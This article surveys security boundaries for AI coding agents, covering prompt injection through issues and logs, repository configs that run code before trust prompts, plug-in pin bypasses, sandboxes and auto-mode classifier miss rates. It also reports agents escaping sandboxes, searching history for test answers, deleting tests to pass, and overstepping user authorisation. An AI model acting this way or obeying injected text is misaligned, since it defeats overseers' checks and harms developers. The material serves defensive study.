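# Trust boundaries for AI agents in software development

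## Security boundaries in software development before and after agents

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, and where something should check them. A login page is one example, and the review that a stranger's code must pass before a project accepts it is another. Companies that write software have long drawn trust boundaries around four places: the developer's workstation; the repository that holds the code and its history; the pipeline of automated jobs (often called CI/CD) that test, build, publish and deploy the code; and production, the cloud servers and databases that customers depend on.

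A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it read files, run commands and change code. They now work in all four places, often using a person's credentials and reading text that strangers wrote. The old boundaries remain, but a different party now makes the decision at each one.

### Four places and what protected them

Developers chose what to run on their workstations. This choice mattered because any program a developer starts can usually use whatever the developer can, including private code, stored passwords and connections to company servers. Gumbley and Ryan's *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* describes developer environments as a long-recognised weak point, since developers need elevated privileges to do their jobs. When a developer opens an unfamiliar folder, the editor Visual Studio Code prompts them to say whether they trust its authors. Visual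 Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that the editor does this because it cannot determine whether the code is malicious. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo Based Attacks* (2026) covers a team member's response to reports of attacks through malicious repositories. The team member said that running code from the folder is inherent to such a tool and that users are free not to trust it, a position that treats the user's answer as the security boundary.

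Before agents, a contributor proposed a change to a repository as a pull request, other people reviewed it, and someone with the authority to merge it decided whether to accept it. Version 1.2 of SLSA (2025), a specification for securing the software supply chain, added a Source Track for threats that arise while people write, review and manage code. SLSA prescribes two-party review as a defense against an attacker who pushes code straight to the main branch. This rule fails if one person controls both accounts, so the specification also tells producers to track reviewers who can independently control a privileged bot, which matters much more once the bot can write code.

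The pipeline often holds the most valuable tokens in the company, including the ones for publishing packages and deploying to production (a token is a machine-readable credential that lets whoever holds it act on a service). Teams could accept this because the pipeline ran fixed scripts, so someone had written down in advance what the jobs would do. SLSA's definition of a build threat also assumes an intended process, since it covers building from a source, dependency or process that the producer did not intend.

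Before agents, security boundaries assumed that only deployed code and a small number of operators touched production. This assumption has changed the fastest. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that a year earlier Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

### The agent loop

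*Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and aims to complete a given goal. The model only produces text. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, loads its context, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness as the layer that turns a stateless model into a working agent.

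A coding agent can be simple. In *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, Valente (2026) built a teaching agent called Ark whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. Ark's model can list files, read a file, search for text, run the project's tests, or finish by returning a patch. Using a small commercial model, Ark solved 8 of 10 maintenance tasks.

Suppose an online shop keeps its payment code in a public repository. A stranger opens an issue (a public bug report) saying that a test of the refund calculation fails, and pastes in the error output. A developer at the shop gives an agent the routine job of fixing the failure.

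The harness sends the model the developer's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call to fetch the issue. The harness fetches it, adds the stranger's text to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model then calls tools to read the test file, run the tests and make an edit, and the harness adds each result to the prompt in turn. The loop ends when the model responds with a message to the developer instead of another tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt. The stranger's text therefore stays in every later prompt until the conversation grows too long and Codex compresses it.

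Codex labels each message in a prompt with a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. The same prompt includes instruction files, which are project files such as AGENTS.md that the harness loads as guidance from the project's owner. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, describes how Codex collects these files from the top folder down to the current one. Codex gives them the "user" role, the same role it gives to whatever the developer types. The labels influence the model, but they cannot prevent it from acting on a sentence in the wrong part of the prompt.

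### Why text can act as a command

Databases once had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of database code into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the data separate so that the database can never interpret it as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no separate category for instructions.

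*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) finds the same property in coding tools, where the developer's intent, retrieved files and tool output are combined in a single sequence with no enforced separation. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares this with an operating system, which keeps each program's memory separate from the others'. All four general-purpose agents examined in that paper mixed trusted and untrusted text in a shared context.

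Prompt injection exploits the mixture by getting an agent to follow text as an instruction when it should only read it as part of its task. In direct injection, the attacker's text arrives through the prompt, for instance because a colleague has been fooled into pasting it. In indirect injection, it arrives inside something the agent retrieves, which is hard to avoid in software development because most of the work involves retrieving things. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists issue texts, review comments, README files, changelogs and error traces as places where injected instructions can appear. Its first example is close to the refund case: a developer tells an agent to fix a numbered issue, and the issue contains hidden instructions.

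An attacker who cannot write to the repository may still be able to attack the agent. *CARI* (2026) describes attacks through test failures, pipeline diagnostics, service logs and deployment errors. The attacker only needs to control a live component whose output the agent will read.

A filter could sometimes catch the malicious sentences, but Jha and colleagues point out that honest repositories are full of instructions too, such as the commands for installing the software. An attack can also work without instructions. A plausible but insecure code example may be enough to mislead the agent, which they call context poisoning. The stranger in the refund case could blame the failure on a security check that is working correctly, and let the agent decide what to do about it.

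Models have become much harder to fool. Anthropic reported that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. The higher figure is probably more relevant to a public issue tracker, where little stops an attacker from trying again. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and advises designers to focus on fixed limits on what the system can do.

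### Borrowed authority

The damage from an injected sentence depends on what the agent can reach, and that problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so it could store usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and named the billing file as the destination. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing file.

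Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and its own licence, and no way to state which it meant to use for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy proposed that whoever supplies a file name should also supply the permission, so that the user's output could only go where the user was allowed to write.

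An agent has a worse version of the compiler's problem. The developer at the shop can read private code and perhaps query the payment database, and the agent inherits that access. If the issue steers the agent, the stranger, who has none of this access, can use the developer's authority. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because a designer can repair an ordinary confused deputy but cannot make a model reliably distinguish between the people whose words it reads.

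The remaining safeguard is the principle of least privilege, which gives every program and user only the access that the task requires. It reduces the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has, but does not prevent the confusion. An agent repairing a refund test needs permission to read the payment code, run the tests and propose a change. It does not need the developer's cloud keys, but it can often find them when it runs in the developer's usual terminal. OWASP observes that many developers run agents with full permissions and automatically accept any action the agents propose.

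A stricter rule came from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which David C quotes with approval. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied literally, this rule would limit an agent that had read the public issue to what the stranger could do. The agent could still suggest a fix, as any outsider can on a public project, but it could not open the shop's private logs. The rule is sound, but it would prevent agents from doing chores that developers would like to hand over, such as comparing a public bug report with private logs.

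Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a quicker test for one kind of harm, data theft. An agent is in danger if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content that can carry an attacker's instructions, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of the three blocks the theft. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector for agents, a single tool that could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests that exposed what it had found. External communication is the hardest of the three to remove, because a web request, an image loaded from an outside address or a link that a user clicks can all carry data.

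An agent with no private data passes Willison's trifecta test but can still delete a database or publish a broken package, so the test is of little use for judging the risk of sabotage.

### Users, models and attackers

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attack. Misuse includes carelessness, such as running a destructive command without understanding it. Misbehaviour means the model takes a harmful action that nobody requested. For example, Claude models have broken out of a sandbox (operating-system or virtual-machine limits on what a process can reach) to finish a task, and have searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

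The developer, the model and the stranger who filed the issue could each cause the same bad change to the shop's code. The developer might order the agent to remove the failing refund test. The model might remove it unprompted to make the test suite pass; OWASP warns that agents do delete tests or weaken what they check for this reason. Or the stranger's issue might lead the model to remove it. An injection filter addresses only the last case, but limiting the agent's access helps in all three. Anthropic gives the example of keeping credentials outside the sandbox, so that nobody can steal them from inside it, whatever caused the attempt.

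The categories also overlap, because an outside attack can look to the model like an ordinary request from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, for example, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a malicious prompt.

### The refund fix, place by place

How far the decisions move depends on how a team runs its agent. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy, L0 to L5, and emphasize the transitions to L3 and L4. At L3, the agent starts to execute actions as well as propose them, while a person supervises and approves individual commands or risky steps. At L4, the person reviews only the finished result. The same product can run at a low level in the morning and at L4 overnight.

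Before agents, a developer would read a stranger's bug report, judge whether the steps to reproduce the bug looked safe, and type the commands on their workstation. Now the model selects the commands and the harness decides whether to run them. According to *Harness Engineering*, a command in Claude Code may go through fixed pattern rules, then a risk check by a language model, then a dialog with the user. Sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of a job, skip the dialog. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records that during 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", which automates the safer approvals, the default on several of its plans. For many developers, software now makes most of the decisions they used to make. Developers still decide whether to trust a folder, and that decision matters more now because the current version of Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* prevents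 agents from running in a folder the user has not trusted.

The fix then goes to the repository as a pull request. Before agents, one person wrote the change and a different person reviewed it. Now the agent writes it, and the reviewer may well be the developer who asked for it. If the project counts the agent's account and the developer as separate parties, a rule that requires two parties is met with only one human involved. That person is also likely to focus on the refund calculation. According to OWASP, the most common review failure with agents is that reviewers look at the change they requested and miss edits elsewhere, for example to the pipeline's configuration.

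The people who wrote the pipeline's scripts used to decide in advance how it would handle a pull request. An agent that can edit those scripts can now propose changes to that process. Some teams also put a second agent inside the pipeline to review or repair incoming changes. This agent can access the organisation's secrets, and it reads whatever the author of the pull request wrote. One countermeasure is the staged write, in which the agent requests a change that a separate component must check and apply.

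The last boundary is production. Before agents, an operator approved the release and ran any query against the live payment records by hand. Where a merge triggers deployment automatically, whoever approves the merge also approves the release. If the developer gave the agent database credentials to look up the refund behind the bug report, the agent's next tool call could alter a customer's record without any release. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats starting a deployment as a high-consequence action that the system must escalate, and it withholds deployment authority from a sub-agent whose only job is to generate tests.

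### Reading, executing and proposing

Across the four places, the agent exercises three powers, and each crosses a different boundary. Reading brings outside text into the model's context. Executing turns the model's output into actions on a machine, with that machine's permissions. Proposing moves the agent's work towards shared code. An injected instruction enters through reading, but Jha and colleagues note that its consequences appear where the agent uses its tools.

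Teams that see an agent mainly as an author of pull requests tend to rely on review, which covers only the changes the agent proposes. By the time anyone opens the refund fix, the agent has already run the test suite on the developer's workstation, perhaps several times and perhaps after installing a package that the issue recommended. Rejecting the pull request doesn't undo any of this. Even Valente's small Ark, which has no general command line and returns its work as a patch, executes the project's code whenever it runs the tests.

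Reading also has side effects. An agent that fetches a web page sends a request to whoever runs the page, and the URL can contain data. Proposing a change can lead directly to execution, because many pipelines start running on a different machine, with different secrets, as soon as a pull request is opened. A team that wants to grant an agent only one of these powers has to check what else it triggers.

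## Opening an untrusted project on a workstation

When a developer opens a stranger's project folder, a coding agent, like many editors, shows a dialog asking whether the user trusts the folder. Nothing in the folder should run until the user says yes. From mid-2025, researchers repeatedly found agents that ran a program from the project before the user could answer. Most of these flaws involved no prompt injection, and some could be exploited before the model had received any text.

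### Claude Code before the trust prompt

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code executing code before the user had consented. In the simplest case, someone reviewing a pull request makes a local copy of the repository (a clone) and starts Claude Code inside it. The repository contains a settings file that defines a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a given point in a session. Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran the hook before displaying the trust prompt.

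Programs normally load their settings first because the settings determine how the rest of the program starts. *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry's report for the security firm Sonar, describes a Claude Code setting that named a script for supplying the user's API key. The harness ran this script at start-up. Project settings overrode the user's own, so a hostile repository could substitute a different script.

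Some settings can do damage without running any program. In *The Claude Code CVE That Should Change How You Review AI-Generated Code*, Antunovic summarises a Check Point Research finding in which Claude Code sent its traffic, including the user's authorization header, to an attacker's server before the trust prompt appeared. Anthropic's fix for the three reports therefore delays parsing the project's configuration, as well as executing it, until the user accepts. Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request arriving from the internet.

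A trust prompt doesn't protect the user if the repository can influence whether it appears. According to Intruder, Claude Code versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 decided whether a folder was trusted partly by reading a Git file that the repository supplied. An attacker who knew or guessed the path of a folder the victim had already trusted could make the file point there, and Claude Code would skip the prompt and run the project's hooks. Version 2.1.84 fixed the flaw.

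A vendor can also switch the prompt off. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) found that Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shipped with Workspace Trust disabled, so it did not ask the user before running a task that a project had set to run on opening.

### Git settings that name a program

Most projects use Git to record the history of their code. Git keeps this history in a hidden folder named .git, along with a settings file for that copy of the project. Some settings contain commands that Git runs. One such setting, core.fsmonitor, names a helper program that tells Git which files have changed, which saves time in large projects. Git runs the helper even when someone only checks the project's status.

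Agents check the repository's status constantly, because the model's context has to include the current branch and what has changed. The harness runs this check itself, so it bypasses the sandbox and the approval step that apply to the model's commands. If a stranger wrote the settings file, the harness runs the program the stranger specified there with the user's full permissions.

Nizry found this flaw in Claude Code too. In November 2025, version 2.0.34 stopped running Git's status command before the trust prompt, but Nizry found that a later version still ran five other Git commands before it. Two attempts to exploit these commands failed. A third succeeded by using the setting that specifies which program Git runs to verify the signatures on past changes. Anthropic blocked this method in version 2.0.71, in December 2025.

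On 1 September 2026, the security firm Manifold Security published eight flaws of the same kind in seven command-line agents. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the hostile program ran before the user accepted the trust prompt. In Qwen Code it ran before the user had signed in, and in Grok Build it ran on the first keystroke. The table combines the fixes listed in that article with the vendors' responses collected in paddo's *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026).

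| Agent | Vendor's response to Manifold | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| goose | Acknowledged the report and published an advisory | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex | Published three advisories of its own | Fixed in command-line version 0.131.0 and in new desktop versions |
| Cursor | Closed the report as a duplicate | Fixed |
| Claude Code | Closed both reports as duplicates | Status request fixed by 2.1.196; cloud review command still open |
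| Qwen Code | Accepted the report | Open |
| Grok Build | Closed the report as a duplicate of one it had called informative | Open |
| Hermes Agent | Gave no assessment after six contacts | Open |

The attack works only if the project arrives as a folder with .git inside it, for instance in a zip archive, on a shared drive or on a USB stick, because an ordinary clone creates a fresh settings file instead of copying the hostile one. In *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it*, Heaton (2026) gives a contractor's handover and a job applicant's coding exercise as likely cases. Heaton knew of no attack that had used any of the eight flaws.

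Cloning is not a complete defense, however. Corgea's *GitHub Copilot CLI* describes a related flaw in which the attacker hides a second, stripped-down repository inside the project. Git can discover the inner repository as the agent moves through the folders, and then apply its settings. The outer project stores the inner repository as ordinary files, so cloning copies it too.

OpenAI's three advisories each cover a different Git setting. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) covers the file-monitoring helper, in both the command-line and desktop versions of Codex. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026) covers a setting that determines where Codex Desktop's automated Git operations find hooks. The desktop flaw in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) used a filter that Git applies to files, and it worked without a trust prompt, approval or interaction with a model. Its severity score is 9.8 out of 10,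 and the other two flaws score 7.3. The higher score is for an attack that requires no action by the victim, but according to OpenAI's description the victim must open the attacker's folder, so the three flaws probably differ less in severity than in score.

The problem was well known before coding agents existed. Visual Studio Code had the same flaw and fixed it in 2021 by running no Git operations until the user trusts the folder. According to paddo, Claude Code instead removes dangerous settings at each place where the harness calls Git. Every new feature that calls Git needs the same treatment, and Anthropic later added the cloud review command without it. Manifold also found the original start-up flaw again in a version from June 2026, seven months after the first fix. When paddo tested version 2.1.259 in September, the hostile helper did not run at start-up, but the test did not include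 the cloud review command.

Waiting for trust seems the better design, since the user only goes a moment without a branch name on the screen and nobody has to know every dangerous setting. Users can do less to protect themselves. Heaton recommends turning off the file-monitoring helper in Git's global settings, but a repository's own settings override the global ones, so a hostile folder can turn it back on. An override that the harness attaches to each Git command takes precedence over the repository's settings, and it stopped the helper in paddo's test.

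### How much the user agrees to

Vendors and researchers disagree about which of these flaws count as security problems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* covers an earlier Manifold report, from July 2026. A cloned repository could make Cursor's command-line agent run a command before the trust prompt appeared. The command ran outside the sandbox, even if the user had switched the sandbox on. Cursor fixed the pre-trust behaviour within three days, then closed the report as "informative", meaning that it had no security impact, and published no advisory. The quick fix is hard to reconcile with that label. Without an advisory, a company that checks its software against lists of known flaws would not know that it needed to update.

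The vendors have a stronger case when the code runs only after the user accepts the trust prompt. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that Anthropic declined a finding of this kind because, under its threat model, accepting the prompt means consenting to the project's full configuration. That position is coherent if users understand what they are accepting. Early versions of Claude Code asked only "Do you trust the files in this folder?" Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* reproduces an advisory acknowledging that this wording did not properly explain that accepting let Claude Code execute those files without asking again.

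Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined what can happen after a user agrees to trust a project but before the user's first request. Codex stores a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skips the hook until the user separately approves that exact definition. But a project could list a local tool server in its configuration, and Codex started that program without a second review. In Claude Code, a project's settings could change where the computer looks for programs, so that when Claude Code called Git, it ran a program of the same name from the repository. Datadog advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

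Consent also lasts longer than users may expect. In February 2026 the security firm Mindgard reported to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that trusting a folder also covers any contributor's later changes to its files. All three closed the reports as not a bug, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. Suppose the developer at the online shop trusts the payment repository in January, and in March a colleague merges a pull request that adds a hook. If the January approval applied to the whole folder, it would cover the new hook. Codex would catch the new hook because it fingerprints each one, but it would miss a change to the script that an approved hook runs.

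Criminals already use trusted projects this way. Datadog cites the Contagious Interview campaign, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that planted the same malicious loader in seven kinds of configuration file, for tools including Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and several package managers. A developer could trigger the loader by opening a folder or installing the project's dependencies.

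### Plug-ins whose pins went unchecked

Code from strangers also reaches a workstation through plug-ins, which add tools, hooks or instructions to an agent. A plug-in runs with the user's permissions, and Red Hat (2026) points out that once the user agrees to install it, it may call scripts and servers that the user never approved individually. If the agent installs the latest version, one malicious change reaches everyone who installs the plug-in afterwards.

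Pinning is the usual defense. Someone reviews one version of the plug-in, and the marketplace that lists it records that version's commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint that Git computes from the version's contents and history. Any change to the code produces a different hash. In May 2026 Anthropic argued on this basis that local tools are easier to trust than remote ones, since a user can read the code, pin the version and know that it won't change.

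Four months later, AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not enforce their pins. The agents requested the version with the recorded hash from Git, but Git also accepts branch names in such requests. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) explains that whoever controlled a plug-in's repository could give a branch the pinned hash as its name, and the agent would fetch that branch's code. No agent checked the received code's hash against the pin. If automatic updates were on, the swap required no user action.

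The attacker must first control the plug-in's repository, which is an obstacle, but such takeovers are not rare. AIR Security's earlier research describes the hijacking of 925 skills (packaged instructions for agents) through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

AIR Security sells its own vetted marketplace, and its claim that no marketplace can fix the flaw needs qualifying. GitHub rejects branch names that look like hashes, so a marketplace that lists only plug-ins stored on GitHub blocks the branch trick, though not the variant that affected Gemini CLI. The headline figure of "millions of agents" therefore probably overstates how many installations an attacker could have reached. AIR Security is right that the missing check belongs in the agent, because only the agent has access to what actually arrives on the workstation.

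Claude Code has had this check since version 2.1.179 and Codex since 0.146.0. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) reported on 21 September that Copilot had no fix and that Gemini CLI, which Google has discontinued, would not get one. Even a properly enforced pin proves only that the plug-in's code is what someone reviewed, and it does not cover anything the plug-in downloads once it is running.

### One file in four roles

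For security, a file's role depends on what reads it rather than on a fixed type such as document or program. A file is data when a program only displays, searches or compares it, and an instruction when a model takes its text as guidance. It is configuration when ordinary software changes its behaviour to match, and executable when the computer runs any of it.

The Claude Code settings file with a hook can take all four roles without anyone editing it. It is data when a reviewer's browser displays it on a pull request page. If an agent reads the file while searching the project, a sentence planted in one of its fields can act as an instruction. When Claude Code starts in the folder, the harness parses the file as configuration, and the hook's text becomes executable when the harness passes it to the command line.

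Each role needs a different check. A filter for malicious sentences can't stop a Git setting that no model reads, and a sandbox around the model's commands can't contain a helper that the harness starts outside it. Labels such as "configuration" can also make a file seem safer than it is. For example, AVID (2026) records a Codex setting for notifying the user when the agent finishes its turn. A project could supply this setting, which named a program to launch.

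Instructions in one file can also lead an agent to change another file that controls what it runs. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex decided which commands were safe to run without approval. Codex misread certain commands in PowerShell, a command language that comes with Windows. If the agent followed instructions in a hostile repository, it could run a Git command without asking the user, and that command could write to Codex's own configuration. The next time Codex loaded the configuration, it could start the attacker's program with the user's permissions.

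The chain could have broken at several points. The model might have refused the instruction, and on macOS and Linux, Codex's default write limits could have blocked the change to its configuration. Those limits would have worked however persuasive the instruction was, so an agent should not be able to edit the files that determine its own permissions. OpenAI corrected the misreading in version 0.131.0.

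### Files that run after the agent has finished

An agent can also endanger the developer's other programs. Docker sells sandboxes in which a coding agent can work without approval prompts. By default, the sandbox shares the project folder with the developer's machine, so the agent's changes appear there immediately. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises developers to treat these changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and review them before running anything.

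The sandbox limits what the agent can do while it works, but it doesn't limit a program outside the sandbox that later reads a file the agent wrote. The agent might change a build script, which runs when the developer builds the project, or an editor task, which may run when the developer opens the folder. It might also change the pipeline's configuration, which runs on another machine once the developer pushes the code. Any sandbox that shares a writable folder with the host has this weakness, however strictly it confines the agent otherwise.

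A developer could review every change Git lists after an agent's work and still run a hostile hook with the next commit. Git hooks are scripts in the .git folder that run when a developer commits or pushes code, and Docker warns that they do not appear in that list. Docker also offers a mode that puts the agent's work on a separate branch, but describes it as a convenience, not a security boundary, because the agent can still reach the whole repository.

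The Git flaws make this review even riskier. Docker recommends inspecting the agent's work with `git diff`, one of the commands that can start the helper named in the project's settings. An agent with write access to the whole folder can change those settings, so reviewing its work could run its code outside the sandbox. It is safer to give the agent its own copy of the repository and fetch its finished work into a clean one, because fetching doesn't transfer the agent's Git settings or hooks. Fetching does transfer build scripts, editor tasks and pipeline files, but a reviewer can read the changes to these before anything runs them.

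## Containing an agent on the developer's machine: Claude Code and Cowork

After a developer trusts a project, the agent still needs limits on which commands it can run there. Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it set these limits in its products, including the designs that failed. When Claude Code launched, the agent could read files freely but had to ask before every write, shell command or network request.

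### Approval fatigue

Anthropic expected this rule to work because Claude Code's users are mostly developers, who can read a shell command and know what it might damage. Within weeks, users developed approval fatigue, paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

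A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a question seems worth reading. Many had also chosen to see fewer questions. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node.js program, which is nearly the same as approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

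Anthropic also tested how well people review permission prompts. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so a developer working on a live payment system would probably refuse more often, but the lack of stakes doesn't explain the decline over a session as easily.

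Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They have stopped checking each step and instead watch for signs that the work is going wrong. This is a reasonable way to supervise one agent running short commands, but it gets harder as commands grow longer and the user runs several agents at once.

### What the operating system enforces

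Anthropic's first remedy was to sandbox the commands that Claude Code runs. The sandbox restricts them using operating system features, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The commands can write only inside the workspace, normally the project folder, and have no network access by default. Anthropic notes that any program a command starts inherits the same limits. The agent rarely has to ask for permission while it stays within these limits, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

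In the refund case, the agent could edit the payment code and run the tests without interrupting the developer. If a package the stranger recommended tried to contact its author's server, the operating system would block the connection.

The file and network limits depend on each other. As Anthropic explained when it introduced the sandbox, an agent with open network access could send out the developer's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other machines), and an agent with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. By default, the sandbox relies more on the network limit. According to Anthropic's documentation, commands can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories, so a hostile command may well find a secret on the disk but have no way to send it out.

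The sandbox also has gaps users might not expect. According to Anthropic, the user turns it on with a command, it doesn't support native Windows, and it covers shell commands but not built-in tools such as the file editor and web fetcher. Those tools run inside Claude Code's process, where permission rules apply instead.

In September 2026, TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested four sandboxes by giving agents a list of attacks and telling them to escape. Claude Code's sandbox blocked writes outside the project but left reads and the network "wide open", and the agent sent a file of planted API keys to an external server. This conflicts with Anthropic's description of network access as off by default. TNG ran every tool in bypass mode, which removes the approval prompts, so perhaps nothing was left to block connections to new destinations. TNG also built two of the four sandboxes.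 Even so, a team that relies on the network limit should test it in the mode its developers use.

### A model as the approver

Some work has to leave the sandbox, such as pushing code or querying a cloud service. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, decides whether to approve such actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project go ahead unchecked, because reads change nothing and the developer can undo edits through version control. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions.

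The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and tool results, so that a sentence planted in a web page never reaches the classifier. A fast first pass makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking, then a slower second pass reasons about whatever the first one flagged. A separate probe scans tool results for likely injections and adds a warning before the agent reads them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

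On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft. It also missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorised. Anthropic's statement that auto mode catches about 83% of such actions comes from this last test. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

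In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, when a user asked Claude to clean up a pull request, the classifier treated the request as consent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

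The newer figures are better, but they come from different tests, so they can't simply replace the 17%. Anthropic reported in August that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. Apollo Research, a safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. In Anthropic's comparison of real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so part of that gap may reflect the kind of work they were doing.

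This evidence makes a good case that auto mode is safer than a tired person clicking "approve", but a weaker case for using it in place of a sandbox. In March 2026, Willison objected that such checks are non-deterministic, and that the default rules let an agent install a project's listed packages, so a poisoned package could get through. By November, Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, acknowledged that the checks in Claude Code and Codex appear to work well, but still preferred a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

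### Small miss rates over many attempts

If a check misses each dangerous attempt with probability *m*, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to auto mode's two miss rates and to the 0.1% rate at which single injection attempts hijacked Claude Opus 4.7.

| Miss rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
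|---|---|---|---|
| 17% (overeager actions) | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 7% (Apollo's attacks) | 7% | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% (single injections, Opus 4.7) | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

Here *n* counts dangerous attempts, and an agent may run thousands of ordinary commands without making one. Misses also aren't fully independent. A classifier that misclassifies a situation once will probably do so again, and an attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. For Opus 4.7, the measured success rate after 100 adaptive attempts was 5–6%, lower than the 9.5% in the table. Rounding could explain the difference, since a single-attempt rate of 0.06% would give about 6%.

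At a 0.1% success rate per attempt, a thousand hostile issues spread across a large organisation's repositories would have a 63% chance of hijacking at least one agent.

In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to evaluate newer models. The testers ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic reported that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, and 19.03% succeeded with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the 5.83% figure may already have been out of date.

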